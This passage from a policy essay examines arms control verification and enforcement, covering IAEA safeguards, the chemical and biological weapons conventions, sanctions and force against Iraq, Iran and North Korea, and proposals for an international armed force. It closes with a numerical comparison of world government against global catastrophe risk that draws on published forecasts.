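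The third setting was the Cold War. American negotiators first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then realised they did not want Soviet officers in their factories. They settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that these arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is not rare. But the INF case suggests that politics affects how serious the problem looks. Soviet leaders dropped their objection to inspectors after deciding that their generals had exaggerated the danger, although the missiles had not changed. Coe and Vaynman credit SALT I to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe credit it to the move to silos. The negotiators probably needed both, since a sharp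 photograph is little help if the two kinds of rocket look the same.

### Nuclear safeguards

Civilian nuclear power and nuclear weapons need much of the same equipment, as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants found in 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore lets members without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and separate plutonium, provided the IAEA can check that they use the material peacefully. These checks, called safeguards, resemble a financial audit.

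The audit's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment to be usable in a bomb, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors plan their visits around the agency's estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. These are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

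At each plant, the inspectors compare the material that should be there with the material that is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and ends with 107 kg, then 3 kg is missing. At most reactors the missing amount should be zero, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle powders and liquids always have some discrepancy, since no measurement is perfect. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent error there would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors cannot rely on accounting alone at a plant of that size, so they also use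 cameras, seals and frequent interim checks.

Critics think the IAEA's figures are too high. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg as its threshold. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Moore points out that even halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections from an agency already short of money.

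The agency's worst failure, in Iraq, had nothing to do with these figures. During the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. As the Carnegie Endowment (2012) explains, they could establish that a declaration was correct but not that it was complete. *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (Pursuit, 2022) reports that Iraq meanwhile built a second set of nuclear plants close to the sites they were visiting. Jacques Baute of the IAEA wrote in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the secret programme went undetected for a decade. Its engineers enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium that inspectors had been checking.

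Iraq's defeat in 1991 gave inspectors far greater powers. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, one inspector called these "dream conditions for verification". The inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme and found no sign that Iraq had completed a weapon.

Other governments would not accept such conditions, and IAEA members negotiated for six years before approving a milder version, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. It lets inspectors visit more places and collect dust. A few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium nearby. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had such a protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

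Governments accepted these inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but Vaynman and Volpe found no mention of wider military risks in the records. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

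Inspectors have more difficulty recognizing nuclear weapons work at the last stage of bomb-making. Testing the explosives that compress a bomb's core takes little space, looks like conventional weapons research and often happens on military bases. For this reason, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran concentrated on reactors and centrifuge plants. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that easy access to Iranian bases could have helped the United States choose targets. A gap in inspections at this stage matters less than it seems, since the rest of a bomb is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium.

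### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons completely and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. This was eleven years after the extended deadline, but it meant the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, which no nuclear treaty has come close to achieving.

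Checking the chemical industry is harder than watching workers destroy rockets. Phosgene, one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The convention therefore sorts chemicals by danger and peaceful use. A country may keep no more than one tonne of the most dangerous group, which includes sarin, for purposes such as research and protection. Inspectors visit only a sample of the plants that make common chemicals, and companies successfully pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. Any member can request a surprise inspection of another member's territory, but none has done so.

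Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Its government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But the OPCW found traces of agents that the government had not declared, and international investigators blamed government forces for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is especially hard to control because waterworks use it. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began working with inspectors, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have links to the old programme, about four times as many as Assad's government had declared.

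Small stocks are even harder to find. In 2018, the year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, attackers used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that Dutch and German intelligence agencies have since accused Russia of increasing its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine.

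These are serious violations, but there are physical limits to the harm chemical weapons can do. Nerve agents do not multiply or spread from person to person as pathogens do, so an army needs hundreds of tonnes to affect a large war. It also needs factories, shells and depots, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding. A government could hide enough nerve agent to murder people or terrorise a town, but it could not easily hide enough to threaten civilisation.

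### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspection body. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. The convention permits germs and toxins in amounts justified by peaceful purposes, including protection against disease, so a flask of anthrax may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner plans to do with it.

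Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, thinks biological weapons have no inspectors because governments considered them less useful in battle than chemical ones. There is some evidence for this. President Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969, and his advisers thought nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. But this explains only why governments did not insist on inspectors in 1972. It does not show whether inspectors could have told peaceful work from weapons work.

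The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing. Its secret weapons organisation, Biopreparat, posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and did some genuine medical work. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who later moved to the United States, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He had run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Many Soviet scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and the convention gave them no way to find out.

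The 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk shows how hard it was to prove a violation even after people had died. The leak killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons plant, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other Western scientists found the official story plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city to interview the victims' families. The team mapped where each victim had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound.

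By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it existed and agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The arrangement broke down within a few years. Russia would not open its military laboratories, and American drug companies disliked having Russian visitors in their plants.

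Inspectors with enough power can sometimes find a biological weapons programme. In Iraq, UN teams visited a factory at Al Hakam that supposedly made animal feed. They became suspicious partly because Iraq had imported many tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and could not account for much of it. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, and after Saddam's son-in-law defected in August it admitted putting them into weapons. But this took the inspectors four years, and they had powers that only a defeated country would accept.

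Members of the convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and admit visitors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would expose secrets of the drug industry and of American defences against germ weapons without catching cheats. These are the two obstacles in Vaynman and Volpe's theory. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. That is probably true of a programme the size of Biopreparat, but much less so of a single laboratory.

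Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. The following summer, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reported that the convention still lacked an effective way to verify compliance. Members are also discussing a mechanism to review developments in science and technology, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. Such reviews would help members see what has become possible, but would not show them who is doing it. Their next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

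### The physical features that make control possible

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because the material for a bomb is hard to make. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. To produce one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium, Iran would have needed roughly 6,000 of its first-generation centrifuges running for a year. A country trying to do this secretly would have to build and power a plant of that size and keep it hidden until it finished. Warships and the missiles counted under START gave inspectors or spies a similar advantage, because they were large and slow to build.

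Inspectors have almost none of these advantages with germs. A bacterium that divides every half hour has more than a billion descendants after 15 hours, so a government could destroy its stock before an inspection and grow it again from one frozen vial. The idea of a significant quantity isn't useful for a virus such as smallpox, because a tiny amount is enough to start an epidemic.

Chemical weapons fall in between, because their ingredients are common but a militarily useful stockpile is large. The difference in the quantities needed probably explains the records of the chemical and biological conventions better than Vaynman and Volpe's scores do. It also means that biological weapons, which have the greatest potential to spread out of control, are subject to the weakest inspections.

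Technology can change these conditions. If engineers learned to enrich uranium with lasers in small buildings that used little power, secret nuclear plants would be harder to find. Shaw and colleagues expect AI to help inspectors combine satellite images with purchase records, but warn that AI and laboratories operated over the internet could hide the early stages of dangerous biological work. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, although the chips and data centres it needs may be easier to count than its uses.

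Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments make rules about behaviour when they cannot inspect a capability. Countries could agree not to attack satellites, for example, without agreeing on which spacecraft count as weapons. The drawback is that nobody can respond until after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a broken satellite but not for a pandemic.

For biology, this leaves the measures that supporters of science governance favour, such as licensing laboratories and screening DNA orders. Iraq is an encouraging precedent, since suppliers' records of growth medium gave inspectors a clue that they could not get from the factory itself.

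## Do agreements hold without a power to enforce them?

Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to decide what to do about it. The IAEA has no soldiers and cannot fine anyone. Governments still keep many agreements that nobody could force them to keep, although Baruch insisted in 1946 that an atomic treaty needed punishment that no veto could block. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain when agreements hold without enforcement.

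### When an agreement enforces itself

Suppose two rival countries decide each year whether to keep an arms agreement. Each gains 3 points if both keep it and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gains 5 and its rival gets nothing. If they chose only once, each would do better by arming whatever the other did, so both would arm and gain 1.

They may choose differently if they expect to face each other every year. Suppose each country keeps the agreement until the other cheats, then arms for good. Let w be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year, so that at w = 0.9 a point next year is worth 0.9 points now. The two choices are then worth:

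keeping the agreement = 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

cheating = 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if w is 0.5 or more. When w is 0.9, keeping it earns 30 points and cheating earns 14. Neither country needs a court or a police force, because each fears losing the other's restraint. Schelling called this fear "the main sanction of an arms-control agreement".

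In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Nobody could compel the Soviet Union to remove it, but American officials said they would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while it stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The dispute took six years, but the delay did little harm because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage.

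Now suppose that, with probability q, cheating gives a government a permanent advantage, worth 5 points every year. Otherwise an arms race follows as before. At a weight of 0.9, cheating is now worth 14 + 36q, which exceeds the 30 points from keeping the agreement once q passes about 0.44. Greater patience raises this threshold only slightly, and never above 0.5, because a patient government also places more value on a permanent advantage.

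Agreements that rely on fear of retaliation are therefore weak where a single successful violation could be decisive. As Schelling's objection to disarmament implies, q is close to zero while rivals have thousands of warheads each, but could be high once they have none. Other countries would then have to detect a secret programme before breakout, in time to rearm or stop it. If such a programme were certain to succeed unless detected, inspectors would need at least a 56 per cent chance of finding it in time.

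The model has only two countries, whereas most treaties against weapons of mass destruction have more than 180 members. If one member builds a bomb, the others would mostly hurt themselves by abandoning the treaty and building their own. So they need a penalty that falls only on the violator, and someone willing to impose it.

### Which treaties have worked

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of the effects of international treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a statistical analysis. They concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the only consistent exception.

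Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, summarised the results for officials in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Treaties also tended to achieve less when more countries had negotiated them, perhaps because each country asked for weaker terms.

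Trade treaties may work because they resemble the repeated game. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* describes how members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against one another. A country that breaks its promise can lose access to another country's market. Human rights treaties provide no such exchange, because one government's mistreatment of its citizens does not make other governments want to mistreat theirs.

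The finding on enforcement is only suggestive for arms control. Poirier and Hoffman treat security treaties as one group and do not count arms-control treaties separately, but there were probably few. The team's research plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, mainly concerned health and did not include arms control among its examples of policy areas. The team also excluded treaties between only two countries, such as SALT I and New START.

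Arms control is also hard to study with these methods. Researchers can compare child labour in countries that did and did not join a treaty, but they cannot count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented. The finding that transparency made no difference is especially doubtful for arms control. When two nuclear powers exchange data, each can respond to evidence of a violation by building more weapons, so transparency supports a penalty that already exists.

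Governments also choose whether to include penalties, and may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments comply with so many treaties because most treaties require little of them. In their view, an agreement that requires a real sacrifice needs stronger enforcement, and disarmament would require a very large sacrifice.

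### Enforcement through trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, Somin's example of successful cooperation between major powers, had a popular aim and well-designed penalties. Its members agreed to phase out CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals and to stop trading in them with non-members. They later agreed to stop importing refrigerators and other goods from them that contained these chemicals. A country outside the protocol could keep making CFCs but would have fewer and fewer customers. Members hardly had to use the trade restrictions. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the restrictions made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined.

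Poorer countries reasonably complained that rich countries had released most of the CFCs. The protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had demanded such help. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. When Russia missed its deadline in 1996, members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid it to close its factories, which it did by the end of 2000. Every country has now joined, and they have phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals.

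In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one ozone-depleting chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012 despite a ban. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and made arrests, and emissions fell again within about two years. The violation went undetected for several years but only slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, whereas a secret weapons programme that ran for as long might already have produced a bomb.

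CFCs were also unusually easy to give up. Chemical companies had found substitutes, and a manufacturer that broke the rules gained only cheap foam or refrigerant. A government that believes its survival depends on a weapon will accept much heavier trade losses. Economic penalties are most promising early in a weapon's development, when a government is still unsure whether it wants one, or against suppliers who would rather keep their customers than sell to a suspicious laboratory.

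### Enforcement by law

The UN Security Council has the strongest legal powers of any international body. It can declare a threat to peace, order all UN members to impose sanctions, and authorise war. It can also make general rules, as it did in 2004 when Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On paper, this rule-making power comes close to what supporters of science governance want from a global authority.

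The UN Security Council can act only if at least nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) vetoes the decision. It has backed a full-scale war against an invader only twice. In 1950 it supported the defence of South Korea while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings, and in 1990 it authorised the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It cannot punish a permanent member, and a permanent member can protect its allies. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end the mandate of the UN investigators who had blamed Syria's government for chemical attacks.

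North Korea's case shows that early detection achieves little when the Security Council will not act. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that samples did not match its declaration, which suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The government gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

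That deal collapsed in 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The treaty allows any member to leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The IAEA referred the matter to the Council, which imposed no penalty. North Korea exploded its first bomb in October 2006, and the Council adopted sanctions five days later.

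Other governments therefore had more than three years' warning after the withdrawal, and about fourteen years' after the first suspicious samples. However, China, North Korea's main trading partner, feared that severe pressure would bring down its neighbour's government. The United States had considered bombing the main reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

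Sanctions became severe only after North Korea had nuclear weapons. China and Russia supported several rounds of them up to 2017, but vetoed another in 2022. In 2024, while buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported on violations. The Security Council's legal powers therefore depend on what its permanent members want at the time.

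### Enforcement by the strong against the weak

Iraq was much easier to coerce. After its defeat in 1991, the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions cut off most of its oil income, inspectors searched the country, and American and British aircraft patrolled its airspace. This pressure disarmed Iraq. American investigators reported in 2004 that it had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and never restarted its nuclear programme.

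Much of the harm fell on Iraqi civilians, who had no say in Saddam Hussein's weapons policy. The economy collapsed, and food and medicine ran short until 1996, when a UN programme began letting Iraq sell oil to buy them. A 1999 UNICEF survey suggested that hundreds of thousands of additional children had died. In 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that Iraqi officials had manipulated the survey and that child mortality had not risen so dramatically. Even so, the economic collapse and shortages caused real hardship.

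The repeated game also requires that a country be better off if it complies. In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The next year Congress made removing Saddam Hussein official policy, so he had less reason to cooperate. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical weapons. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq, and did not return for four years.

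In November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a last chance to cooperate. The new inspectors found no banned stockpiles and asked for more time. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded without a further resolution, and the war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 civilians. The invasion was meant to enforce disarmament, but Iraq had already disarmed. The invading states had judged the evidence and chosen the punishment themselves, and nobody could make them wait for the inspectors to finish.

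Iran's 2015 agreement with six major powers was an attempt to make enforcement more predictable. Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 per cent and limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations. American officials estimated that this lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. If one of them formally accused Iran of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them.

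This stopped a permanent member from protecting Iran, but the United States faced no equivalent penalty. President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade and, by the IAEA's measure, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

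On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on the 13th, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined the attack. In September, Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal to bring back UN sanctions, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

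The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants but also ended most inspections. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It also does not know what has happened to the highly enriched uranium, which inspectors measured regularly before the bombing.

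The United States has been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026. A ceasefire began in early April, and the two governments reached an interim deal in June. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. A week later, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran said they would do so only after a final agreement (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

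Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that in the three months to mid-November inspectors had visited only Iran's undamaged Bushehr power station, that talks were deadlocked, and that people were speculating about new strikes. Iran's security chief has also refused to send the country's enriched uranium abroad under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

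Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access. Iran's government answered at the IAEA in November that inspectors would help its enemies "gather intelligence for a renewed attack", and pointed out that the sites had been under safeguards when they were bombed. Coe and Vaynman described this danger in their work on inspections. Iran may be using the danger as an excuse, but a government with nothing to hide would have the same worry.

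Force can delay a nuclear programme and sometimes end it. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Saddam responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor by starting a larger and more secret programme. The strikes on Iran clearly reduced its capacity to enrich uranium, but they may have strengthened its wish for a bomb, and they made it harder to find out whether Iran wants one.

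Weak states can also learn from what happened to others. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons. The United States attacked Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but has negotiated with North Korea, which has them. A government that fears attack may conclude that it should finish a weapon before anyone can intervene.

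### Schelling's international armed force

None of these methods is much use against a great power. When the United States concluded that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, it complained for years and then withdrew, and Russia kept the missile. A world body would need its own forces to enforce disarmament on such a country.

In 1962 the American government officially proposed an outline for general and complete disarmament, under which countries would reduce their armed forces in three stages while a UN peace force grew until no state could challenge it. Lincoln Bloomfield's *Foreword* (1963) to a collection of essays on the subject called the plan "limited world government (without labeling it that)". Bloomfield suspected that officials had not fully understood what they were proposing.

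In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), from the same collection, Schelling considered how such a force would deal with industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons. He warned against expecting an ideal strategy for the force, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could hardly find one for themselves.

Suppose the force has to stop the United States from rearming. If it has only conventional weapons, a few hidden American warheads could destroy its main bases. If it has nuclear weapons, threatening to use them would mean threatening to kill millions of people in one of its own member countries. American leaders had a similar problem in the 1950s, when they threatened "massive retaliation" against communist aggression. The threat was believable if the Soviet Union attacked American cities, but much less believable if it seized a small piece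 of territory.

A careful violator would therefore move in small steps. It might recruit more police than the rules allowed, then close one province to inspectors, then reopen a single plant for supposedly peaceful reasons. No single step would seem worth a war. In his 1960 essay, Schelling wondered whether an international authority would have the resolve to make an "awful collective decision" in response to such "nibbling". Some members would be allies of the violator, and others would depend on trade with it.

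The force would also need a chain of command. Louis Sohn, Clark's co-author, suggested a committee of five to seven commanders, preferably all from small nations, so that no general could become a dictator. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965) objects that Sohn gave no evidence that a committee could command an army. A committee protects better against a coup, but it would respond more slowly to a surprise attack, when the force might have only minutes. National governments face the same choice when they decide how many people must agree to a nuclear launch.

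Sohn and Schelling disagreed about where to put the force. Sohn suggested islands such as Malta, Iceland and Ceylon, which would be easy to defend. Schelling preferred bases inside the large industrial countries. Troops stationed near a weapons plant could occupy it within hours, whereas troops on Malta would first have to invade. But a host government could surround the troops on its soil and hold them hostage. The troops might still deter the host government, as the American garrison in West Berlin deterred the Soviet Union. That garrison was far too small to defend the city, but attacking it would have started a war with the United States.

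*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* adds that no state should be able to cripple the force by withholding factories or supplies. If American companies made its aircraft engines, for example, the United States could ground its planes by refusing to deliver spare parts. The force would have to control a good deal of industry or keep large reserves, and either would make it more like a state.

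A world force would also need war plans against its own members. Schelling noted that NATO could not acknowledge or plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive, even though its members were friendly and faced a common enemy. A world force would have no outside enemy, so every serious plan would be for fighting a member. Schelling expected any force that was more than a symbol to need a strategy, and countries would compete to shape it. This is an early version of Waltz's warning that rivals would fight over control of a central agency.

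The force would have a large advantage compared with a state today, because its opponents would begin without nuclear weapons. A few dozen well-protected warheads would give it a decisive lead over a country that needed months to build its first. It would have more difficulty with a country that had hidden some bombs, or one that the other members were unwilling to fight. It would then be in much the same position as the United States facing a nuclear rival.

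In a reply to Schelling's pessimistic 2009 essay, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the United States and Russia would never reach a disarmed world unless their relations had already improved, so neither would be so quick to suspect the other. This is probably true of the day they gave up their last warheads, but relations can deteriorate again within a generation, as theirs did after the 1990s.

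## Would a world government lower the total risk?

A world government with a police force strong enough to stop any country from rearming would be worth having only if it prevented more harm than it caused. Supporters usually describe the wars it would end and critics the tyranny it might become, but a fair comparison has to include both, along with the danger of establishing it.

### The comparison in numbers

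Five quantities matter:

- A is the chance of a catastrophe this century if the world stays divided into separate states.
- G is the chance of a catastrophe that remains under a world government.
- K is the chance that the world government becomes a permanent tyranny.
- w is how bad that tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe, so w = 1 means equally bad.
- M is the risk of making the change, for example from a war over who controls the new government.

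If the risks are small enough to add together, a world government is the better choice when

A > M + G + wK

Suppose A is 15 per cent, G is 5 per cent, M is 2 per cent and w is 0.8. If K is 8 per cent, the right-hand side is 2 + 5 + 6.4 = 13.4 per cent, and a world government is better. If K is 12 per cent, the right-hand side is 2 + 5 + 9.6 = 16.6 per cent, and separate states are better. The two are equal when K is 10 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

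The break-even value of K is (A − G − M) / w, and it changes a great deal with the other inputs:

| Assumption | A | G | M | w | World government is better if K is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15% | 5% | 2% | 0.8 | 10% |
| The government prevents fewer disasters | 15% | 10% | 2% | 0.8 | About 4% |
| The transition is more dangerous | 15% | 5% | 6% | 0.8 | 5% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as catastrophe | 15% | 5% | 2% | 2 | 4% |
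| The world is safer to begin with | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| The world is very safe to begin with | 1% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.8 | Never better |

Countries can also delay forming a world government. If catastrophe risk is spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay would add about 1.1 percentage points of risk in the starting case. The delay would be worthwhile if people used it to design a constitution that lowered K by more than about 1.4 points.

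### Estimates of catastrophe risk

The best-known estimate of A is Toby Ord's one in six. It covers extinction and every other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Adding a separate term for tyranny to this estimate could therefore count the same danger twice.

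Most of Ord's total comes from advanced AI, at 1 in 10, and pandemics, at 1 in 30. He gave nuclear war and climate change only 1 in 1,000 each. Ord wrote in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that he rated nuclear war so low partly because nobody had shown how an all-out war with present arsenals would lead to extinction. By 2024 he thought the nuclear risk had risen and the climate risk had fallen, while the news on pandemics and AI was mixed. He did not publish new numbers, because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. These estimates are too rough to show whether a world government would lower the total risk, because a difference of a few percentage points would reverse the answer.

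In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate existential risks. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median specialist's estimates as a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

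For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

Survey results differ partly because surveys define catastrophe differently. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 study in which 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted financial losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much.

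There are also good reasons to doubt the forecasters. The 2022 participants argued for four months, with money offered for persuading others, and hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. The superforecasters had also given only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on such short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The forecasters' accuracy so far therefore does not show whose estimate of A to use.

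The wording of a question can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold. Specialists are probably less swayed by wording, but they still disagree widely. In another study, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

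### How much of the risk a world government would remove

G is even harder to estimate than A, because there has never been a world government. Jebari and Adler expect one to reduce most of the main dangers, from nuclear winter to asteroids, but concede that it is hard to predict by how much.

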